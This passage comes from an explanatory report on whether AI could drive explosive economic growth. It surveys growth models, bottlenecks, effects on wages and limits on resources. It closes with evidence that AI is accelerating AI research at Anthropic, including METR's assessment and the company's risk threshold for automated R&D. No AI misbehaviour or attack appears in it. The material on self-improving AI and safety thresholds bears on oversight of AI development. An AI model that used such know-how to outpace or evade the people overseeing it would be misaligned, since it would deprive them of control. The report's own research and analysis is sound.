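| Rich country today | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 1.58 times |
| Rich country, if output still produced more people | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 2.42 times |
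| Machines do all the work | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 2.50 times |

In a rich country today, only capital and technology respond to output, and the sum is well below 1. Davidson uses this to explain why growth stopped accelerating after the demographic transition. He thinks this explanation is more likely than the alternative that ideas became harder to find. In the models he examines, growth would have kept accelerating in the twentieth century if higher output had still produced more people.

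The fourth row of the table supports his view, but the second row shows that the answer depends on land. If ideas had been as hard to find in a farming society as they are now, the population loop would not quite have made growth accelerate. It would do so today only because land has become a much smaller part of the economy.

Land could become important again if machines made everything else abundant. If inputs that nobody can increase accounted for more than 32% of output, b would be below 0.68 and growth would not keep accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about 100-fold before these limits stopped it, even if machines used energy and land no more efficiently than today. Growing 100-fold would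 take about 18 years at 30% a year.

### Growth from copying alone

New ideas may not even be necessary for very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu also analyse an economy in which technology never improves and people invest in AI workers and ordinary capital. They calculate that output grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the fraction of output that people save and invest. The cost is what it takes to build a system that does as much work as one person.

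To estimate that cost, they use the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. In 2023, that much computing cost about $15,000. The saving rate then has to be at least 20%, which is normal in many Western countries.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 calculations a second raises the cost to $150,000, which would require people to invest everything they produced. If each AI worker also needed a robot body costing $100,000, roughly the price of an industrial welding robot, the required saving rate would be 83%. Erdil and Besiroglu also ignore wear and tear. If the machines lost 30% of their value each year, the required rate would double to about 40%, a level some East Asian countries have reached.

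Other assumptions make the calculation too cautious. The price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, and software may come to use computing power more efficiently than the brain does. Developers can also train a system once and run millions of copies, whereas every person has to learn separately. But a sudden demand for millions of AI workers could push up the price of chips. The calculation is better evidence that cheap cognitive work could expand very quickly than that the whole economy could.

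### How likely is growth of 30% a year?

World output has never grown by anything close to 30% a year. Davidson replies that growth has risen above its previous range before. In the data he uses, it first exceeded 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. China's economy grew an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, though it was catching up with countries that already had better technology. These examples show that growth can exceed past rates, but not that it can reach 30%.

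Economists have generally not expected growth to explode. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, the experts' average forecast for yearly growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1%, and all of them thought there was at least a 90% chance that it would stay below 5%. But the experts saw growth rates only for the twentieth century, the survey did not mention advanced AI, and they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10.

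Davidson estimated a more than 10% chance that growth will exceed 30% at some point this century. He reached this by multiplying two estimates: an over 30% chance that people develop sufficiently advanced AI in time, and an over one-third chance that such AI then raises growth that much. The first of these estimates dates from 2021, before most of the evidence about what AI can do. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100.

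Regulation is one of Erdil and Besiroglu's main reasons for doubt. Governments could restrict the largest training runs or require people to supervise AI in courts and hospitals. But they think such rules are unlikely to hold everywhere for decades, because any country that didn't apply them would gain so much. They compare AI to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which Britain tried to keep to itself by banning exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s Britain had given up the bans. The comparison is imperfect, since Britain wanted to use the machines itself and tried only to stop others from having them.

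### Software, chips and the rest of the economy

The models above have one kind of research, but AI depends on several that feed into one another. Davidson and colleagues model them as a network. In a simplified version, the amount of work that AI can do is

machine labour = software efficiency × chip quality × number of chips

In the technological loop, better software lets the same chip do more work, including research into better chips, and better chips allow more software research. In the economic loop, AI produces more goods, or research raises productivity in general, so the economy can invest in more chips.

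A loop accelerates when each improvement adds enough machine labour to make up for the greater difficulty of the next one. We can work this out separately for each part of the economy, holding λ at 1 and the number of human workers constant.

- In hardware research, d is 0.2. Doubling chip quality makes the next improvement 2^0.2 = 1.15 times as hard, but it also doubles machine labour. If machines do 20% of the research tasks, twice the machine labour raises research effort by the same factor of 2^0.2. Above 20%, the loop accelerates by itself.
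- In software research, d is 1, so doubling efficiency makes the next improvement twice as hard. Even if machines do all the research, twice the machine labour only doubles the effort. Growth is then constant, exactly on the borderline.
- In general research, d is 3.1, so doubling productivity makes the next improvement 8.6 times as hard. Output rises 2.8-fold once investment has caught up (2^1.5, because labour's share is two thirds and 1 divided by two thirds is 1.5). Even full automation raises research effort only 2.8-fold, which is too little.
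- In the production of goods and services, full automation means that twice as many machines produce twice as much output, which pays for twice as many machines. This is also on the borderline.

The loops reinforce one another, so none of them has to reach the threshold alone. If f is the share of tasks that machines do in each part of the economy, growth accelerates when

f(software) / 1 + f(hardware) / 0.2 + f(general research) / (3.1 × 2/3) + f(production) > 1

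| Where machines do the work | d | Weight in the sum | Automation needed if nothing else is automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 1.00 | 100% (borderline) |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5.00 | 20% |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.48 | Not enough even at 100% |
| Production | – | 1.00 | 100% (borderline) |
| All four equally | – | 7.48 | 13% |

The last row gives Davidson and colleagues' result that growth would accelerate if AI did a little over 13% of the tasks in every part of the economy. They also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. The sum is then 1 + 0.05 × 6.48 = 1.32, and simulated output becomes infinite within six years.

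This condition sets no minimum growth rate, so an economy just above the threshold could take a long time to reach 30% a year.

### What the low thresholds depend on

Hardware research contributes two thirds of the total weight because its d is so low. The next table shows how the sum responds when one value of d changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Automation needed everywhere | Sum with all software research and 5% of other tasks automated |
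|---|---|---|
| Original values | 13% | 1.32 |
| Hardware d = 1 | 29% | 1.12 |
| Hardware d = 3.1, as in general research | 36% | 1.09 |
| Software d = 0.5 | 12% | 2.32 |
| Software d = 2 | 14% | 0.82 |

The 13% threshold therefore depends mainly on hardware, while the six-year scenario depends mainly on software. If d for software is above about 1.5, the sum in that scenario falls below 1 and growth does not accelerate.

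The d of software is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues show that when technology grows steadily, λ/d equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that AI companies' research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, which gives a d of 1. But the efficiency estimates they collect range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times a year, for the whole process of developing a model. If research effort triples each year, d ranges from about 2.7 down to about 0.5 across these estimates. Research effort is also hard to measure, because AI companies publish little about how they divide their spending between researchers, experiments and AI that does research.

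The benchmark also assumes that there are no bottlenecks, which amounts to setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 1. Under this assumption, when machines do 20% of the tasks in hardware research, doubling machine labour always raises research effort by 15%, however much machine labour there already is. If σ is lower, the effect shrinks as machine labour becomes abundant. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

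Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81% of the tasks in American private business in 2023, yet growth had not accelerated. Most of those machines do not belong in the sum, because better software does not double the work of a lorry or a lathe. Computers do gain from better chips and software, but their share of business income has fallen even as they improved.

### How long does each turn of the loop take?

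The sum shows whether growth would accelerate, but not when. Hardware research has the strongest loop but also one of the slowest. Ord points out that a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades to develop. A better way of training AI models takes months, and a change to the software around a finished model may take seconds.

A 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how much the result depends on these times. He imagined that AI had taken over the research that doubles computer speeds. If the first doubling took two years, researchers running on the new computers would work twice as fast and need only one year for the second, then six months for the third, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years. But if building a new generation of chips always took at least six months, computer speeds could never double more than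 twice a year. Ord thinks that such minimum times are very likely, so growth could speed up as machines replaced human researchers, settle at a much faster but constant rate, and finally level off.

Ord also argues that Davidson and colleagues model a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. In their model, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers but leaves their ability unchanged, much as a larger population contains more inventors but not cleverer ones. Developers could instead use the improvement to make each AI researcher more capable, so Ord regards the efficiency model as a lower bound on what self-improvement could do. The bound holds only for the feedback the model describes, since formulas of this kind also leave out any ceiling on technology.

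Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that is good at improving algorithms from AI that is useful elsewhere in the economy. Software can check automatically whether a program runs faster, so AI may improve quickly at such tasks without getting much better at work that is harder to judge. Software efficiency could then accelerate without economic output accelerating too. In Davidson and colleagues' terms, the loop within software would be strong, but better software would add little to machine labour elsewhere.

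Even within software, acceleration might be temporary. Suppose training a model has two stages that each account for half of the cost, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and further progress on that stage barely lowers it. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's maximum speed, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed.

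The economic loop can begin within one industry, before the national economy changes. An AI company with better models earns more revenue or attracts more investors, so it can buy more chips and data. This is already happening, but to keep going at that pace, the industry would eventually need a larger economy to pay for it.

### How much would it be worth investing?

*GATE* (2025), a model by the research organisation Epoch AI, makes both automation and investment endogenous. The automated shares in GATE depend on how much computing power people pay for, whereas Davidson and colleagues' condition takes them as given.

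The economic model is a feedback loop. Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software. Some of this compute is used to train larger AI models, which can do more kinds of tasks, and the rest to run more copies of them. Automation raises output, and an imaginary planner divides that output between consumption and reinvestment to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. Expanding chip production rapidly is expensive, and users of the economic model can also set limits on how efficient hardware and software can become.

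Epoch AI reports that growth can become explosive in this model, with more than a fifth of yearly output reinvested in AI. According to its later commentary, the model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, and half of what the world's workers earn in a year. The planner invests so much because full automation would let AI do most of the work those wages pay for.

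The gap between $25 trillion and actual spending could mean that the world is missing an enormous opportunity, or that the model leaves out good reasons for caution. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much computing power each task requires and counts benefits that a private investor could not turn into profit. When Epoch AI adds uncertainty about how much computing automation requires, the planner may invest less or wait longer. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data and competition between companies, and Epoch AI says it still needs to calibrate the model with real-world data. The $25 trillion figure therefore measures how valuable full automation would be under the model's assumptions, but it is a poor guide to how much anyone should have spent.

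GATE is more cautious than the other models in that it omits AI's effect on general research. Epoch AI left this out partly because it would often make growth hyperbolic, and a planner cannot sensibly compare plans that all lead to infinite consumption. GATE's results therefore suggest that a loop through AI hardware, software and production could be enough for explosive growth without faster progress in other fields.

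### Would people share in the growth?

In this loop, the growing population is made up of machines. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that people could lose their place in production as horses had when tractors arrived. Horses were also a reproducible input, and farmers bred more of them when horses' work was valuable. Once tractors could do that work, horse prices and breeding collapsed, even though food output kept rising.

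Workers could face a similar problem through their wages. Investors will keep adding AI workers as long as each one earns more than it costs, so the pay for work that AI can do falls towards the cost of the machine. This is Malthus's argument applied to machines, with the cost of chips and electricity as the subsistence income. If an AI worker costs $15,000, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, a person doing the same work could earn at most about $15,000 a year, even if the chips wore out within a year. If the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, the limit would be below $1,000 a decade later.

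One reply is that people, unlike horses, can move to many other kinds of work. If some essential tasks still need people, abundant machines could make those tasks more valuable and raise wages. People may also prefer a human for some jobs, such as caring for the sick. GATE includes only the two extremes, in which displaced workers either all move easily to other tasks or all leave work for good. It does not model wages, so it cannot show who gains. The reply also weakens as AI comes closer to doing every task, which is when growth accelerates most.

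More machines might not make people richer, just as output in a Malthusian economy could grow without making anyone permanently richer. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth is harder to achieve if only human consumption counts as output, because the same number of people would have to consume far more each. They answer that consumption per person has plenty of room to rise. Raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people in their own country would multiply output many times over without any new technology, if there were enough resources.

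The most important difference between workers and horses is that people can own the machines and can vote to tax them. Suppose that output grows by 30% a year, that labour now receives two thirds of it, and that wages eventually fall to nothing. After ten years, a government that distributed just 5% of output would be paying out as much as all workers earn today. To benefit from this growth, households that live on wages would need shares in the machines, or a government willing and able to tax their owners.

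## How much do tasks that still need people slow the loop?

Davidson and colleagues' low thresholds for explosive growth depend on the assumption that abundant machine labour can make up for a shortage of people. If every task is essential, machines can only partly make up for that shortage, and the tasks not yet automated hold back the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti estimate the size of this effect, first for a fixed list of automated tasks and then for one that keeps growing. Their figures here are from March 2026 unless otherwise dated.

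### Infinite productivity at some tasks

Suppose that machines become infinitely good at a group of tasks that earn a share s of all income, and that nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, every task exerts a drag on total output, which shrinks as more of the task gets done. A task's share of income measures its share of the total drag. Unlimited output from the group removes the share s and leaves 1 − s, and the exponent converts the remaining drag into output.

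| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of income) | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all paid work (33%) | +11% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Half of the whole economy (50%) | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

Unlimited free software would therefore make the United States about 1% richer if σ is 0.3. The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough stand-in for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of income, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive tasks. Even infinite productivity at all these tasks would raise output by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Charles Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%.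 This matches the formula when σ is 0.2.

Holding everything else fixed is a severe assumption, because it leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the labour available for those tasks would double and, with σ at 0.3, output would rise by 48% instead of 19%. That is probably too optimistic, since an accountant may make a poor electrician. But people often shift to other tasks within their own job. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more of them, with higher pay, because they do more than read scans.

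By the same arithmetic, a drop in productivity at a task can lower output far more than an equivalent gain raises it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites two results from Jones and Tonetti's model for tasks worth 1% of output. If productivity at these tasks rises tenfold, total output rises by less than 1%. If it falls tenfold, total output at first falls by 68%. The 68% fall also fits a σ of 0.2, and at 0.3 the fall would be 39%. This assumes that nobody can quickly move workers or machines to the broken task, but it shows why an economy full of weak links could lose more from a failure in automated systems than it gained from automating them.

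### A loop with weak links

The gains look small partly because the formula holds the list of automated tasks fixed. In Jones and Tonetti's dynamic model, the list grows as part of a feedback loop.

1. **Output pays for research.** A constant share of output goes to research, and another 20% to new machines and buildings.
2. **Research produces ideas.** Ideas get harder to find, with d at 3 and λ at 1, as in the estimates by Bloom and his co-authors.
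3. **Ideas improve machines more than people.** If machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950, 1% more ideas make machines 4.13% more productive at each task and people only 0.5%.
4. **Better machines take over more tasks.** Firms hand over a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply.
5. **Output rises and pays for more research.** Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research as well.

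Population grows by 1% a year whatever happens to income, so the old loop through food and families plays no part.

The long-run result depends on the last few tasks that need people, and we can learn little about those from the past. Jones and Tonetti therefore simulate three cases. In one, machines eventually become cheaper than people at every task, and growth explodes. In another, 3% of tasks always need people, and growth of income per person eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the baseline case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

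### Φ, the strength of the feedback

In the baseline case, one number determines whether growth explodes:

Φ = (λ / d) × (p + m × c / (1 − c))

p and m are the percentages by which 1% more ideas improve people and machines, and c is the long-run capital share, about 36%. Machines' improvement is weighted by c because that is their share of income. Dividing by 1 − c accounts for investing part of the extra output in more machines.

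On past business patterns, Φ is (1/3) × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) = 0.95. If all machines improved as fast as those in the computer industry, m would be 9.96 and Φ would be 2.06. Growth explodes when Φ is above 1, even if the population is constant. When Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at the rate

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1%, this is 19% a year. The economy would need a very long time to get there, but machines would in the end multiply the effect of population growth 19-fold.

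They would not replace it, because if the population stopped growing, as the United Nations expects to happen worldwide this century, n would be zero and income growth would eventually fade. The loop therefore still depends on people when Φ is 0.95, but not when it is 2.06.

The first value is too close to 1 to tell which kind of loop the economy has. With the other numbers unchanged, Φ would pass 1 if the capital share settled at 38% instead of 36%, or if d were 2.8 instead of 3. The capital share was already 42% in 2023. In Jones and Tonetti's January version, which used a higher σ, the feedback under past business patterns was strong enough for an explosion.

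Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that connects Φ to measurable quantities:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + x / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The table applies it with their figures of 0.5% for people's improvement and 3% for output growth.

| Tasks that machines take over each year | σ = 0 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
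|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% of those remaining (half the estimate) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 1.7% (business since 1950) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 1.50 | 1.83 | 2.07 | 2.83 |

At the computer industry's pace, growth explodes even if σ is zero. At half the estimated business pace, it does not explode for any σ in the table, and with σ at 0.3 automation would eventually support growth of only about 1.3% a year, less than today's. Whether growth explodes therefore depends more on the pace of automation, a number Jones and Tonetti took from ChatGPT, than on σ.

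### Two simulated futures

Both simulations start in 2020 and compare income per person with what it would have been at steady growth of 2% a year.

| | Past business patterns | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| Income in 2040, compared with steady growth | 1.03 times | 2.4 times |
| Income in 2060, compared with steady growth | 1.13 times | Infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

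In the first simulation, whether machines eventually take over every task makes almost no difference for 75 years. The share of tasks that need people falls in all three cases, and whether the last of these tasks can be automated matters only near the end.

The forecast for 2060 is also less sensitive than Φ. The extra income was 19% in the January version, 13% in March and 15% in slides that Jones presented in May. Although only the January loop would eventually have exploded, the January and March versions give much the same outlook for someone starting work today.

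Despite its strong feedback, the second simulation takes nearly 40 years to reach infinity. A simple hyperbolic curve with the same Φ and the same initial growth would take 23 years, but in the simulation machines first have to take over the weak links. The simulation's dates are too early, because the American economy did not start growing by 4.2% a year in 2020. If the economy switched to this path in 2026, it would reach infinity in the mid-2060s.

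### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Research has weak links too. Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by Benjamin Jones, studies this problem. According to Jones and Tonetti, it uses cost shares, as the static formula does, and suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research.

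The static formula shows how this could happen. If AI did half of a laboratory's work, measured by cost, infinitely well, research effort would rise by 35% with σ at 0.3. If the scientists it replaced all moved to the other half, effort would rise 2.7-fold. This gain is large, but faster chips and better software would add nothing to it as long as AI could do only the first half.

In the extension of Davidson and colleagues' model that includes bottlenecks, growth can still explode if the list of automated tasks grows fast enough.

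How fast is that? The weak-link model of Aghion, Jones and Jones gives a rough answer for a field in which machine labour is already abundant and the number of human researchers is constant. Moving people to fewer tasks raises research effort in proportion to

(1 / share of tasks that still need people)^(1 / (1 − σ))

Each doubling of a technology makes its next improvement 2^d times as hard, so growth accelerates only if the same doubling lets AI take over enough tasks to multiply research effort by more than 2^d. The table uses Davidson and colleagues' values of d and sets σ to 0.3.

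| Field | d | Share of the remaining human tasks that AI must take over with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | 0.2 | more than 9% |
| Software research | 1 | more than 38% |
| General research | 3.1 | more than 78% |

If half of software research still needed people, the next doubling of software efficiency would have to bring that share below 31%, and the one after that below 19%. Whether AI progress keeps up that pace is an empirical question that can't be settled with the benchmark model or the static formula.

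The same test applies to Jones and Tonetti's whole economy. At the pace they estimate for business, machines automate 69% of the remaining tasks with each doubling of ideas. The threshold is about 70% because people also improve a little, so the economy falls just short of it, consistent with Φ being just below 1. At the computer industry's pace, machines would automate 94%. The two groups of economists therefore disagree more about how quickly machines will automate the remaining tasks than about the role of bottlenecks.

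### Is past automation a good guide to AI?

Coey doubts that it is. His essay, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, responds to the January version of the paper, but most of its objections also apply to the later one.

In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same percentage. Coey expects inventors to concentrate on the bottlenecks, because solving them is most profitable. San's study of farm patents supports him, since inventors patented most for the tasks that used the most labour. Concentrating on bottlenecks would automate the remaining tasks sooner than the average pace of progress implies. But strong incentives don't always bring quick results, as inventors had good reasons to build a cotton picker decades before they made a practical one.

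Coey also thinks AI could change research itself by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower d, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ. If d fell from 3 to 2, Φ on past business patterns would rise from 0.95 to 1.4. FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from an American think tank, instead predicts that the returns to research will fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. Neither source estimates how much AI will change these numbers.

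Two more of Coey's proposals would change the structure of the model. One is to separate ideas about AI from other ideas, as Davidson and colleagues do, because a single stock of ideas cannot represent AI that improves itself. The other is to add digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. Digital workers would matter only if they were good at tasks that other machines do badly, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task where they are cheaper, and society can already build more machines.

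Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, disagrees more with the inputs to Jones and Tonetti's model than with its equations. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presented in 2026. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because general-purpose robots will be able to learn them. He thinks the model would produce roughly the growth he expects if it used these assumptions.

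He is right that their data could not show such a break, because the series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems could do much of the work they do now. His own evidence is strongest for cognitive tasks. For example, tests by the research group METR show that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. He extends the pattern to physical work partly on the basis of research into robot dexterity. Even if he is right about what robots will be able to do, factories would still have to build enough of them to replace people across the economy, so electricians would still be a weak link after the first robot could rewire a house.

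### How high is the ceiling?

Tasks that always need people cap the level of output, while some other limits only delay growth. The table gives estimates of the highest income per person that automation alone could support, compared with 2023. They start from Jones and Tonetti's estimates that machines did 81% of tasks and earned 42% of income in 2023. They also assume that machines become unlimited, everyone moves to the tasks machines don't do, and people get no better at those tasks.

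| Tasks that always need people | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 times | 3.2 times | 6.2 times |
| 5% | 6 times | 8.5 times | 25 times |
| 3% | 12 times | 18 times | 69 times |
| 1% | 45 times | 85 times | 620 times |

A few permanently human tasks therefore rule out infinite income but still allow a great deal of growth. If 3% of tasks stay human and σ is 0.3, income per person could in principle grow by 30% a year for about 11 years before reaching the ceiling. After that, the ceiling would rise only as fast as people got better at those tasks.

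### Energy, land and materials

Conversable Economist notes that AI cannot create land or natural resources. The benchmark condition for explosive growth assumes that machines can replace such fixed inputs without limit, so they weaken the loop without stopping it if they earn less than about 32% of income. If they are weak links, which other inputs cannot fully replace, they cap output however small their share. Suppose land and natural resources earn 5% of income and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them and everything else is 0.3. Unlimited machines and labour would then raise output only 3.6-fold, or 20-fold if σ is 0.5.

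That ceiling holds only if people cannot find more resources or use them better. If the usable supply rises tenfold, so does the ceiling. Land is the closest to a fixed input, though people can build upwards and grow more on each hectare. The supply of materials depends on mining and recycling, which people can expand at a cost.

Limited energy delays growth at first and caps it only later. The Earth receives far more energy from the sun than people use, so the supply can grow enormously, but only as fast as people or machines can build power stations and transmission lines. McCluskey expects energy to replace labour as the main limit on growth after 2030.

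Ordinary growth would eventually reach the same physical limit. At 3.5% a year, world output would be about 30 times as large after a century, and FAI quotes the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that there are enough of the resources people now use to support this. At 30% a year, output would reach that level in 13 years, leaving much less time to find substitutes. A physical limit that seems remote at today's growth rate could therefore stop explosive growth early.

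### Experiments, adoption and regulation

Experiments that take time limit how fast technology can improve, but not how good it can eventually become. Suppose that breeding a better wheat variety takes ten years, two for analysis and eight for growing seasons. AI that did the analysis instantly would shorten this to eight years, so breeding would be only 25% faster. Breeders could make each round more productive by testing many more varieties at once, but they could not start the second round before the first harvest. Jones and Tonetti's model has no minimum time for research, so actual growth would be slower than its explosive path.

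Slow adoption also slows the loop, because output that arrives later pays for research later. In the model, firms hand over a task as soon as a machine is cheaper, whereas the tractor took about forty years to spread. Jones says that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race for them in the American desert. AI software can spread much faster than tractors did, since nobody has to build a new machine for each user, but firms still have to reorganise their work around it, and physical tasks also need equipment.

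In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think such growth would require five assumptions to hold, the first of which is fast automation across the whole economy. They regard 4–5% a year as a more reasonable baseline, which is still well above the growth in Jones and Tonetti's first simulation. Growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, while 16.6% would make them ten times as rich. Moll and Imas have also bet that growth in American income per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They make no claim about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.

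Regulation can either delay growth or cap output. A rule that keeps AI out of hospitals for ten years postpones the gains. A permanent rule that a doctor must examine every patient creates a task that always needs people, whatever machines can do. How much such a rule limits output depends on how much human time it requires. If the law requires an hour of a doctor's time for each patient, the number of doctors limits the number of patients, but if one doctor may supervise any number of machines, the rule hardly limits output.

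### Demand for what stays scarce

As machines make some things cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on the rest. Economists call the rising cost of the rest Baumol's cost disease. In FAI's example, televisions have become cheap while health care and child care have become more expensive. The shift in spending reduces the effect of further automation on growth. If a sector that receives 30% of spending grows by 30% a year, it adds 9 percentage points to total growth. If its share then drops to 3%, the same growth rate adds only 0.9 points.

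Whether this is a delay or a cap depends on why the other things are scarce. If machines cannot provide child care yet, growth picks up again once they can. If parents insist on a human carer, child care caps output like any other permanently human task. Such a preference can preserve a weak link that technology could have removed. FAI points out that coffee machines already work without a barista, yet customers in Washington still pay for baristas, whose wage was $17.47 an hour in 2023.

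There may also be too few buyers. Moll and Imas assume that somebody will buy the extra output and that firms will invest in producing it, which is harder to count on if wages fall as machines take over. According to FAI, production could temporarily outrun consumption, but governments and central banks can correct the shortfall by supporting demand. On that view, weak demand would delay growth without capping it. But if most income goes to the owners of machines, who already have most of what they want, governments might have to redistribute that income as well as lower interest rates to keep demand high.

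## Is AI already feeding back into its own improvement and into output?

The feedback loop through machines has three links that economists can measure separately. AI can speed up AI research, AI companies' earnings can pay for more chips, and AI can raise output in the rest of the economy. By late 2026, there is substantial evidence that AI speeds up AI research. Funding for chips still depends heavily on investors, and gains in output hardly appear in surveys of firms.

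### More code

The most detailed figures come from a share filing by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Claude wrote over 90% of the code Anthropic added in September 2026, and in the third quarter each engineer added more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to a Chinese news report on the filing, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

The amount of code is a poor measure of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic essay reporting that code per engineer had risen about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. If the two figures count the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold within a quarter, and nobody has reported a comparable jump in AI progress. When code takes almost no work to produce, people also ask for programs that would never have been worth a day of an engineer's time.

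The share of research that Claude leads is more informative. Anthropic put it at 26% in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the March figure as 1% and describes Claude-led research as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic divides its model research into 378 kinds of task and weights each by the staff time it takes, so a task does not count for more because it produces a lot of code. But Anthropic's own models rate the tasks, and the company has not published the individual ratings.

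### Faster progress

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up research there. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best evidence so far. It relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

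METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of this acceleration. If that is right, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress can also speed up without feedback. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

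Anthropic's warning threshold is a doubling of progress plausibly caused by AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that it had not reached a factor of two, but a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

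### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The numbers below illustrate the two steps of the argument.

1. **Algorithms are only part of progress.** Better models come from better algorithms and from more training compute, and AI researchers speed up only the algorithms. If each normally supplies half of progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2).
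2. **Researchers are only part of research.** They also need computing power for experiments. If work and experiments matter equally, tripling research effort with the same experiments takes nine times as much work, because the square root of 9 is 3.

Cotra estimates that researchers needed a 4- to 9-fold gain at the start of the speed-up and perhaps a 10-fold gain by now, because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain.

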